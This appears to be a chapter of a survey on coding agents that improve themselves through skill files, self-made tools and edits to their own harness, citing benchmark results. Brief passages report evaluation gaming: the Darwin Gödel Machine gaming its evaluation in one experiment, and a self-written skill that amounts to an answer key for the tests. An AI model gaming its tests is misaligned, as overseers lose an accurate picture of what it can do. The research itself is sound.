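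The lines worth keeping seem to be specific ones that an agent could not easily work out from the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping standing text only if its benefit justifies including it in every run, and notes that a short command can reduce overall resource use if it prevents failed attempts. By that standard, the shop's file should probably keep the line about `uv` and the warning about the 25-minute suite. The stock-test command is worth correcting rather than deleting, and the line about flaky tests should name the one test it was about.

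## Skills and tools that the agent writes for itself

A twenty-step procedure that the agent uses once a month would waste space in an instruction file. A skill keeps it in a separate file, which the agent opens only when it needs the procedure. Skills can contain programs as well as text, so an agent that writes skills can also make its own tools.

### Voyager

The best-known early example is Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing short programs. Researchers from Nvidia and several universities released it in 2023, and it ran on GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed a task, such as making a pickaxe, and wrote a program for it. The harness ran the program, and GPT-4 corrected it using the error messages and the state of the game. Once another GPT-4 call judged the task complete, Voyager stored the program in a library, indexed by an embedding of its description. For later tasks, it retrieved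 the programs with the closest descriptions, and new programs could call old ones.

Minecraft suited this approach because its rules stay the same, so a program for mining iron keeps working. A procedure for a software project may stop working within months because the project changes.

### What a skill file contains

Many harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, load skills in the same open format. A skill is a folder with a file called `SKILL.md` and, optionally, scripts and reference documents. The online shop might have this invented one:

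```
---
name: intermittent-stock-test
description: >-
  Find out why a stock test fails only on some runs.
  USE WHEN: a test in tests/inventory passes and fails on the same code.
  NOT FOR: tests that send email.
---
1. Run `python scripts/repeat.py TEST 50` and count the failures.
2. If any run fails, look for two operations that read and write
   the same stock count.
3. Fix the conflict and repeat step 1.
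4. Finish only after 50 passes in a row.
```

At the start of a session the agent sees only the name and the description. If they seem to fit the task, it loads the numbered steps, and it runs the script at step 1. The "use when" and "not for" labels follow a template in *VisualEvolve* (2026), a system that writes skills for visual reasoning. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public sources, with some double counting. Most skills are short. In the large sample that the team could download, the median `SKILL.md` had about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the skills consisted of that file alone.

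A self-written skill starts when the agent, or another model, identifies a procedure worth keeping in past work. In *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a coding agent does this by writing code that searches stored trajectories and counts recurring failures, since reading them all in full would take a lot of compute. The same agent then adds, edits or deletes skills in a library. A new skill needs a description as well as a procedure, because the agent uses the description to decide when to load the skill.

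A skill may need revision after some use. According to *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), rereading the skill file is not enough to find its faults, because the agent decides whether and how to follow each instruction. The faults show up as bad actions that recur in the trajectories of related tasks. Even a successful run may contain bad actions if the agent recovered from them. When a skill is redundant or no longer correct, the agent can merge it with another or retire it.

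### Tools made during a task: Live-SWE-agent

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, had an agent create and revise tools while it was solving an issue. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines in which the model can only run shell commands, and changed nothing but the prompts. The agent works as follows:

1. The first prompt contains the issue and explains how to write a tool as a Python script. It asks for at least a simple editing tool and adds that tools need not be general.
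2. The model issues one command, which may inspect or change the project, write or revise a tool, or run one.
3. The harness returns the output, along with a request to reflect on the work so far and decide whether a new tool would help.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model submits its patch or reaches a limit of 250 steps or three dollars.

The agent often wrote itself an editor. The standard `sed` command finishes without an error even if it finds nothing to replace, so a model may think it has changed a file when it hasn't. The agent's editor printed a warning in that case. For an issue in a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display records in MARC, a format for bibliographic data. It could hardly have known it needed this script before looking at the problem, which is the main reason not to make all the tools at the start.

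On SWE-bench Verified, the agent did better with tool creation on all four models, at similar cost:

| Model | Solved without tool creation | Solved with it | Cost per problem, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | 4 → 5 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 28 → 27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | 56 → 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | 46 → 48 |

With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the public SWE-bench Pro problems at 73 cents each. SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-built tools, solved 43.6% with the same model. On 60 SWE-bench Verified problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, while three agents that had rewritten their own code beforehand (a kind covered in the next section) solved 50.0% to 56.7%. For two of the three, the rewriting took more than 500 hours.

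The repeated reminder in step 3 seems to matter. On a sample of 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool creation, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with the reminder as well. The sample probably overstates the effect, since the gap between 62% and 76% is seven problems and the same model gained only 4.8 points on the full set.

A developer's account on the website of ngrok, a networking company, fits this result. The developer built an agent called bmo, whose system prompt included an instruction to build a tool as soon as it ran into difficulty. Over nearly 100 sessions it made 11 tools, but it built or greatly improved only two while doing other work. It left the rest for scheduled maintenance sessions.

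At the end of each task, Live-SWE-agent discards the tools it wrote. This keeps a bad tool from affecting the next task, but the agent has to write a new editing tool for each issue. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools as skills.

### From trajectories to skills: CODESKILL

*CODESKILL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write and manage skills for a coding agent whose weights stay frozen. The small model reads one or more trajectories, then writes a new skill, revises an old one, or does neither if nothing is worth keeping. Some skills give a strategy for a type of task, such as locating a fault. Others describe how to react to an event, such as a particular error message. The model compares each skill with similar ones before adding, merging or dropping it. The harness later puts matching skills straight into the coding agent's prompt, so the agent does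 not have to choose them.

The small model first learned from examples by a larger one and then from trial and error. For each skill it wrote, it received the reward

$$R = \lambda R_Q + R_A R_E$$

Here $R_Q$ is a judge model's score for the skill's text, and $\lambda$ sets how much that score counts. $R_E$ is the coding agent's result on a related task with the skill, minus its average result without it. $R_A$, between 0 and 1, is the judge's estimate of how closely the agent followed the skill.

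If the agent normally solves a task 40% of the time and solves it on its one attempt with the skill, $R_E$ is 0.6. If the agent largely ignored the skill, $R_A$ might be 0.1, and only 0.06 would count towards the reward. This reduces the memory-reward trap described earlier, where a useless item gets credit for a success it did not cause. The signal is still noisy because one successful attempt can be luck.

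CODESKILL raised the average pass rate from roughly 29% to 40% across SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 and EnvBench, which tests setting up software environments. That is 11.03 points above the agent without skills and 5.10 points above the best competing method. The test problems were held out, and the training included nothing from Terminal-Bench 2. These are good results for a fixed coding agent, but some of the learning is now in the weights of the skill writer, where a developer can't read it or delete it line by line.

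A lesson from one trajectory may depend on details of one repository. To avoid this, *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agents* (2026) first looks for evidence that recurs within a repository, then for patterns that hold across several. Ten skills made this way from one set of training problems improved performance on two other benchmarks, with different models and harnesses.

*Socratic-SWE* (2026) instead uses skills to design new practice tasks for training the agent. It extracts the skills from the agent's attempts and sets the tasks in real repositories. After three rounds, the agent solved 50.40% of SWE-bench Verified, 7.80 points more than at the start.

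### Revising the skill writer: MetaSkill-Evolve

CODESKILL's method of writing skills stays fixed once its training ends. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, made the method itself editable by storing it as a meta-skill, a skill for improving other skills. It consists of five text files. They explain how to diagnose a failure, find related past attempts, decide how many new versions to try, propose an edit, and apply it. (A later section describes an improver skill in a commercial product, Warp's.)

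In each round, the system runs the current skill on some training tasks and picks the worst failure. Five agents, each following one of the five files, then edit the skill in response. The system scores the edited versions on validation tasks, and only a version that scores higher than its parent can be edited further. After every second round, the system writes up the recent edits and their results as if they were a failed task. The same five agents then use this report to rewrite all five files.

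The aim is a meta-skill $m$ with high productivity, which the paper defines as the average improvement over $K$ edited versions $s_1, \dots, s_K$ of a skill $s$:

$$\text{productivity of } m = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{U(s_1) + \dots + U(s_K)}{K}\right] - U(s)$$

$U$ is the accuracy that the agent reaches with a skill. To choose what to edit next, the system uses a weighted sum of accuracy, estimated productivity and a bonus for versions it has rarely chosen. It may therefore pick a mediocre skill whose edits keep helping rather than a better one that has stopped improving.

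None of the three benchmarks involves repairing software. OfficeQA asks questions about documents, SealQA asks questions that require searching, and ALFWorld is the household benchmark from the memory experiments. With the model Gemma 4 31B, held-out accuracy was:

| Skill | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.78% | 29.17% | 92.31% |
| Written by hand and fixed | 36.09% | 29.41% | 90.38% |
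| Evolved with a fixed meta-skill | 48.94% | 37.21% | 92.31% |
| Evolved along with the meta-skill | 55.32% | 45.26% | 94.23% |

The evidence is better for revising the task skill than for revising the meta-skill. The system with a fixed meta-skill also made only one edited version at a time and could not draw on other lines of edits, so the last two rows differ in three ways. In a separate test, the full system ran for another round with one more revision of the meta-skill and scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, no better than with a fixed one. The difference between the ALFWorld figures is what one extra success in 52 tasks would produce. The roles and order of the five agents never change, which also limits the recursion.

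### Human-written and self-written skills

*SkillsBench* has 87 tasks in eight fields, each with automatic tests and a set of skills selected by people. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain in software engineering was smaller, at 11.6 points, possibly because models already know more about it. The skills came from the top quarter by quality, so ordinary public skills probably help less.

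They also tested self-written skills on three of the combinations. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve the task directly. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
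| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills lowered scores more here than in an earlier version of the benchmark, where *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of 1.3 points.

Li, Liu and colleagues audited a small number of trajectories, mostly cases with extreme differences. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI trajectories, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An ignored skill should leave the score unchanged, so this doesn't explain why the scores fell. In the Claude Code runs, the agent had to write its skills and solve the task in the same trial, and in one case it was still writing its skill when the trial ended.

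In another task, the agent wrote a skill that described a 3D scan as being in millimetres, with no caveat, and included a script to convert the units. In both runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The researchers later changed the test to accept millimetres too, so the task may have been ambiguous. The self-written skill that succeeded most clearly listed the exact elements the tests would check, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

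Eight months after the first version of *SkillsBench*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill^∞*, got much better results from skills that an agent had written and tested. They used 83 of the tasks, with Codex and the model GPT-6 Luna:

| Skills | All tasks | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 40.0% |
| Self-written before attempting the task | 42.9% | 41.4% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% | 47.1% |
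| Tested and revised, initial meta-skill | 55.9% | 54.3% |
| Tested and revised, improved meta-skill | 60.7% | 65.7% |

Their agent starts with a template that contains no advice on the task. It reads the trajectories of agents that used the current skill, works out what went wrong, and writes one or two new versions. It tests each version and sends it to a reviewer that has a separate context. The reviewer rejects versions that make no substantive change or that no agent loaded. The agent may try up to four versions of each skill. It had earlier used the same procedure to improve its meta-skill, without access to the scoring.

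Writing each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens. Improving the meta-skill took about as many tokens as writing eleven skills, but the agent could reuse it for all 83. In natural science, finance and cybersecurity, human-curated skills still scored higher than the agent's own, at 68.6% against 51.4%. Perhaps those tasks depend more on expert knowledge that an agent can't easily learn by trial and error.

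### Why the results differ

Feedback is the most likely explanation. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, skills written in advance scored 42.9% and tested skills scored 60.7%. The model, harness and tasks were the same, so the strength of the model can't account for that gap. When writing the tested skills, unlike those written in advance, the agent had seen attempts fail and could check whether a repair worked. However, the tested skills also took far more computation, and the comparison does not separate the value of feedback from the value of that extra computation.

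The two experiments also measure different abilities. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that *SkillsBench* has an agent write skills for one known task and use them immediately. That is close to asking for a plan before the work starts, and it does not test whether an agent can extract something useful from fifty finished jobs. Tao and colleagues optimised a separate skill for each task, so each skill only had to work on one type of problem. A maintenance agent would fall somewhere in between, since bugs in one repository share commands and conventions but have different causes.

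Stronger models seem to make better tools. In Live-SWE-agent's 50-problem sample, tool creation lowered GPT-5 Nano's score from 44% to 14% because the model often got stuck in a loop. But a stronger model is not enough, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both did worse on *SkillsBench* with skills they had written themselves.

Writing a good skill and carrying it out are also separate abilities. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), weak models wrote better skills when they had evidence of failures and a meta-skill to guide them. Some still failed even with a correct procedure, for example by editing a script without rerunning it.

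### How skills fail

A vague description can keep a skill from loading. The agent bmo had a skill for recording the user's corrections and preferences, but used it only twice in more than 60 sessions. The developer attributed this partly to the skill's thin description and partly to the difficulty of watching for corrections and preferences while doing other work. A skill for writing a short review at the end of each session worked every time, because the agent didn't have to judge when to use it.

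A skill's description can also trigger it on the wrong tasks. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) warns of brittle rules that depend on surface words such as "urgent". One of its revisions kept a useful procedure for confirming orders but limited it to just after the agent places an order. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) found that generally encouraging medical agents to use their skills more often was not enough, and instead revised the description and the instructions together.

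Even a good skill on a suitable task can hurt performance if it replaces a simpler approach. The curated skills lowered the average result on 13 of the 87 *SkillsBench* tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In the trajectories examined, some skills prescribed a needlessly complex procedure, and others directed the agent to a program it could not debug.

Tools can also hide assumptions that no longer hold. One search tool that Live-SWE-agent wrote saves context by skipping certain folders and showing only the first 20 matches. If the agent saved this tool and used it in a later task where the code it needed was the twenty-first match, the search would miss it. The shop's skill has a similar weakness. Fifty runs would almost certainly expose a race condition that causes a failure in one run out of five, but they would miss one that causes a failure in one run out of 500 about 90% of the time. A self-made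 tool may also be unsafe outside the task it was made for, which a later section covers.

Overlapping skills can contain conflicting advice. *SkillsBench* tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. These were different tasks, so the number of skills may not be the cause of the gap. CODESKILL's merge step is one way to limit overlap, but merging makes files longer. The longest skills in *SkillsBench* added only 0.7 points, although that result comes from five tasks.

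Finally, a library can become too large to search well. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially as agents went from being told to load every curated skill, to choosing which ones to load, to choosing with distractors mixed in from a collection of 34,000 skills. *SkillsBench* had found that agents usually opened the curated skills, but each task came with only a few. If each description took 50 tokens, a list of 34,000 skills would take 1.7 million, so the agent would have to search the list and might never see the right skill. A good skill with a poor description would then rarely be used, and a cleanup based on usage counts would delete it.

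## Agents that edit their own harness and workflow

Writing a skill doesn't change the program that loads it. But that program is also code, with its own repository containing the prompts, the tools and the loop that calls the model. Like any other software, it has bugs and missing features. An agent that can repair Django can also repair the source code of its own editing tool.

Harness editing is more recursive than most of the methods described so far, because a change to the harness can also help the agent make later changes to itself. For example, an agent whose editing tool can only overwrite whole files might give itself a command that replaces a single passage. It will then make fewer mistakes when editing Django, and it can use the same command the next time it edits itself. The line about `runtests.py` helps the agent fix Django bugs but doesn't help it write more such lines.

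To improve itself, an agent has to decide what to change and then make the change. Coding benchmarks mostly test whether it can make the change, because the bug report already describes what is wrong. The main systems differ in whether a fixed procedure, another model or the agent itself decides what to change.

### From fixed designers to SICA

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues, used a language model in a program that improves other programs, then ran that program on its own code. People set a fixed objective, which was the quality of the solutions the program produced. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), by Hu, Lu and Clune, used an unchanging "meta-agent" to write new agents, test them and store them in an archive for later reference.

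Neither system was a coding agent that improved itself, according to Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. STOP worked on small algorithmic puzzles, and the meta-agent in ADAS edited a single function in a specially designed language. Their own agent, SICA, both solves coding tasks and rewrites its whole Python codebase. After each round of tests, the best version so far reads the archive of earlier versions and their results, picks an improvement and implements it. "Best" means the highest utility:

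$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, $c$ the cost of a problem in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. A timeout halves the result. Saving a dollar per problem counts as much as gaining five percentage points of accuracy, so a slightly less accurate agent can rank higher if it is cheaper.

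SICA's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over fifteen rounds, which ran mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cost about $7,000 in total. The agent wrote itself tools that edit part of a file and, in the ninth round, a tool that parses the code to find where a name is defined.

Progress was uneven, with scores of 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13, 53% in round 14 and 51% in round 15. A score on 50 problems has a standard error of about seven points, so a single rise or fall is weak evidence of a real change, and the highest of sixteen scores tends to overstate the agent's ability. But the last two scores were both above 50%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

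SICA gained little on problems that depend more on reasoning than on tools. In a separate run on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the model o3-mini scored 87% and 79% by itself, while the starting agent averaged 76% across the two. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the components SICA added to encourage reasoning interrupted the reasoning that o3-mini had learned in training.

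### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

SICA always builds on its best version. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, can build on any working version it has ever produced. (This is a different team from the one behind ACE.) It starts with one simple agent that has a shell and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of its 80 iterations produces one new agent:

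1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the records of a task it failed, including its log, its patch, the hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
3. The parent carries out the request in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
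5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The agent therefore implements a change that another model has specified. The request in step 2 must not be specific to one issue or repository. Because o1 has access to the hidden tests, its requests could in principle have included answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no hard-coded solutions, although the system gamed its evaluation in another experiment, which the next section covers.

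The draw in step 1 favours agents that score well and have few children. For agent $i$, with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ children that can still edit code, the probability is

$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50%, and the second falls as an agent has more children. Three invented agents show the effect:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Chance of selection |
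|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already tried four variations on it, so B is the more likely choice. Even C has a chance. The rule paid off in the run on SWE-bench Verified, where two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their own parents. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped both. (Later work on choosing among changes, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine and ELITE, belongs to the next section.)

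### What it found

The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. The Polyglot result is the fairer test because it covers the full benchmark, most of which the search did not use. The same agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection, which suggests that some of its gain was specific to those tasks. The SWE-bench figure comes from a subset of the benchmark that also guided the search, and the first 60 tasks in that subset all came from two projects, Django and the documentation tool Sphinx.

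A human developer might have made most of the changes in the final SWE-bench agent's ancestry. The agent added an option to view a range of lines, then replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps a single passage and makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. It also made the harness summarise the conversation when the context window overflowed.

Other edits changed the workflow. The agent added a check that a patch changes more than test files, and a step to try again if the patch fails the check. A later version tried to produce three valid patches, ran existing tests on each, and had a model choose among them. The next version also provided the earlier patches and their test results as input to each new attempt.

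Three attempts use more computation than one, which may explain some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. Comparing agents on equal budgets, as Zhou and colleagues' fourth criterion requires, would have measured the value of the new design more directly.

The researchers also tested the final agents with other models and on the other benchmark:

| Test | Starting agent | Final agent |
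|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent developed on SWE-bench clearly transferred to Polyglot, where it did nearly as well as the agent developed there. The evidence that the Polyglot agent transfers to other models is less convincing. Its search had used o3-mini for the tasks, and with either Claude model its changes added about three solved exercises out of 225. The two Claude results look more like a near-failure to transfer than the further evidence of generality that Zhang and colleagues cite them as.

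One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, mostly because testing is expensive. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench, compared with $5 on Polyglot.

### What the controls say about recursion

A rising score does not show that recursion helped. A fixed agent that keeps proposing changes might have found the same improvements. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran versions of the system with one part removed:

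| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifying agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

In the version with a fixed modifying agent, the starting agent makes every change, no matter how good the other agents become. This removes the recursion but keeps the search, making the system similar to ADAS. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best estimate of what recursion added.

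A plausible explanation is that later agents broke themselves less often. In the full system, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes. Better editing tools would raise that share. The full system therefore had more working candidates to choose from, even if the ideas behind its changes were no better.

The version with no archive involves almost no selection. It always modifies the latest agent that can still edit code, so a bad change harms the agent that has to make the next one. With no way to return to earlier versions, it gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. A version that always starts from the best agent, which resembles SICA's rule, did much better but still scored about ten points below the full system on SWE-bench.

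These comparisons have weaknesses. The full system cost more than twice as much as either main control (about $10,000 each on SWE-bench). But the fixed modifying agent's progress slowed early, so more spending might not have helped it much. The paper reports repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. An 11-point gap on SWE-bench is probably more than noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

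The recursion was also incomplete, because the agent could edit its tools, prompts and workflow but not the model, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the diagnosis by o1.

The scores are now outdated, since mini-SWE-agent later scored much higher with newer models and no self-modification. The controls remain useful because they compare versions of one system running on the same models.

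### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that getting better at coding also makes an agent better at improving itself. That seems reasonable when the agent's job is coding. But in *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that learning to write better poetry would not make an agent better at changing its own code. They extended the earlier system so that the agent can also edit the method it uses to improve itself.

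A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. At the start, the meta agent is a model with a shell and an editor, whose only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It has access to earlier results and the number of iterations remaining. It may change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls. The model, tasks, evaluator and iteration budget stay fixed, as does the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

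Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when both used the same models and ran for 80 iterations. Being able to edit their own improvement procedure gave hyperagents no clear advantage in coding, but they did about as well without the older system's diagnosis step, which people had designed for coding.

The difference was larger on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Hyperagents reached a median of 71.0% on test papers over five runs, while a version with a fixed meta agent stayed at 0%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the starting agent failed by answering in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer. The original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59.0% after people rewrote its diagnosis step for the new tasks,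 and its difference from hyperagents was not statistically significant.

The meta agents built themselves a log of past scores and a memory file. One noted that the latest version accepted 94% of the papers and got only 52% right. It attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous version and planned explicit criteria for rejection. These notes guided later changes to the program, so the agents' memory helped them modify themselves.

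To test whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They measured

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}^{(k)}} s(A') - s(A)$$

where $A$ is the starting task agent, $\mathcal{A}^{(k)}$ the set of task agents that the meta agent produces in $k$ attempts, and $s$ the score. (In practice they picked the best agent on validation tasks and reported its gain on test tasks.) The meta agent stayed frozen throughout, so the measure captures how good it already was at producing improvements. They then transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither from earlier runs on paper review and robot control:

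| Transferred part | Median gain after 50 attempts | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that self-modification can improve the ability to make improvements. The benefit came almost entirely from the meta agent. The worst run with a transferred meta agent beat every run without one, except one that scored 0.56.

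However, the starting task agent again failed because of its output format, so a meta agent that had dealt with that problem before had an advantage. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 iterations, meta agents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Experience gave them a faster start, but there is little sign that it improved their final performance.

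In another experiment, the agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. In every run they soon arrived at a known method that adds a bonus for rarely tried options, much like the formula in Anti-Persistence. The average test score across paper review and robot control was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim self-accelerating improvement.

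### Meta-Harness: an outside agent with the full history

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed designer, as in ADAS, but a much more capable one. The designer is Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, running on the model Opus 4.6. It writes harnesses for other models and never edits itself, so this is not self-modification by the strict definition. But it shows what a strong coding agent can do when its task is to write a harness.

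The system stores the source code, scores and full execution records of every candidate harness in ordinary folders. The designer searches them with standard commands, works out why earlier candidates failed, and writes new ones. It can build on any earlier harness. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. In the most demanding setting, the designer read a median of 82 files per iteration, and testing one harness could produce up to 10 million tokens of records. GEPA, by comparison, worked from about 8,000 tokens per evaluation.

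The full records seem to matter a great deal. In a test on classifying texts, Lee and colleagues varied what the designer could see besides the code:

| Available to the designer | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries were no substitute for full records. A harness may drop a piece of information early in a task and fail because of it many steps later, and a summary can leave out the detail that connects the two. This resembles Yu and colleagues' finding that a model could locate faults in an agent's memory much better with detailed records than with the outcome alone. The result comes from one kind of task, though, and full records also take the most resources.

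The harness that the search selected scored 48.6% on held-out test sets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and gave the model less than a quarter as much extra text. In a separate search on olympiad mathematics, the designer wrote a method for retrieving solved examples. The method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used in the search.

The evidence on coding is weaker. The designer started from two strong existing harnesses and searched for a better one on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and the researchers used the same tasks for the final score. The new harness solved 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two starting harnesses, a difference of one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues checked the code for answers to specific tasks, which would not detect subtler tuning to the benchmark.

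The search does show the designer reasoning about causes. Its first two candidates each combined a structural repair with new prompt wording, and both did worse than before. The designer suspected the wording they shared, so it tried the repairs without it. After more setbacks, it left what already worked unchanged and added something new, which produced the best candidate.

The designer ran in Claude Code, which solved only 58.0% of these tasks with Opus 4.6. The harness it produced did much better, mostly because the designer had started from a good one. The researchers did not try moving the designer into the new harness and letting it continue from there, as a recursive system would.

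### What models change when they can change anything

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, studied what coding agents do when people ask them to improve another agent. VeRO is a test environment that saves every version of the target agent, hides the test data and limits the number of evaluations. In 105 runs, coding agents improved simple agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, with a budget of eight evaluations per run. One comparison used the same coding agent and model but changed what it was allowed to edit:

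| Task | Original | Prompts, tool descriptions and parameters | Any code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions (GAIA) | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Customer service (TAU-Bench) | 38% | 42% | 55% |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 61% | 69% | 73% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 87% | 88% | 86% |

As with SICA, the freedom to edit any code helped most on tasks that need tools and hardly at all on reasoning. Raising the budget to as many as 32 evaluations did not help on the science and mathematics questions. The unrestricted agent averaged 61%, compared with 54% for the restricted one. GEPA matched the restricted agent's average when the researchers ran it 15 more times with the narrower permissions.

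The agents mostly edited prompts, even when they could edit anything. Ursekar and colleagues used a model to label the changes agents made between successive evaluations. After the first evaluation, the agents changed prompts more than half the time at every stage, and the variety of their changes dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that agents fall back on editing prompts when more ambitious changes bring no improvement.

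Rewording prompts may be a sensible way to use eight evaluations, since it seldom stops a program from running. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, nearly half of the new agents could no longer edit code. But the table suggests that this caution also has a drawback. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents may have built more tools partly because the instructions to o1 requested a feature or tool that the agent could add or improve. The kind of change an agent makes to itself is therefore weak evidence of what it would choose without such instructions.

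Simple agents had more room to improve than sophisticated ones. The best gain on GAIA was 11.5 points for an agent with four tools and a 25-line prompt, and 6.9 points for one with six tools and a 140-line prompt. Detailed design advice worked best for the simple agent, while minimal instructions worked best for the sophisticated one. Some improvements on one benchmark lowered scores on another. For example, a new tool that checked answers in several steps raised the simple agent's GAIA score by 5.8 points but lowered its SimpleQA score by 17.8, because it added needless work to easy questions.

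Changes sometimes carried over to other models. Those made to a customer-service agent using GPT-4.1 mini also raised its score with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 59% to 81%. But a change that helped GPT-4.1 mini on GAIA lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 26% to 21%. A developer who switches models would need to retest the old changes.

Ursekar and colleagues also tried three runs on Terminal-Bench 2, starting from the Terminus-KIRA harness with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The harness solved 27 of the 89 tasks before the runs, and 30, 27 and 33 after them. The public leaderboard lists the unmodified harness with the same model at 33.7%, or 30 tasks. Two tests of an unchanged harness can therefore differ by about three tasks, which is more than Meta-Harness's two-task lead over the next-best agent with this model.

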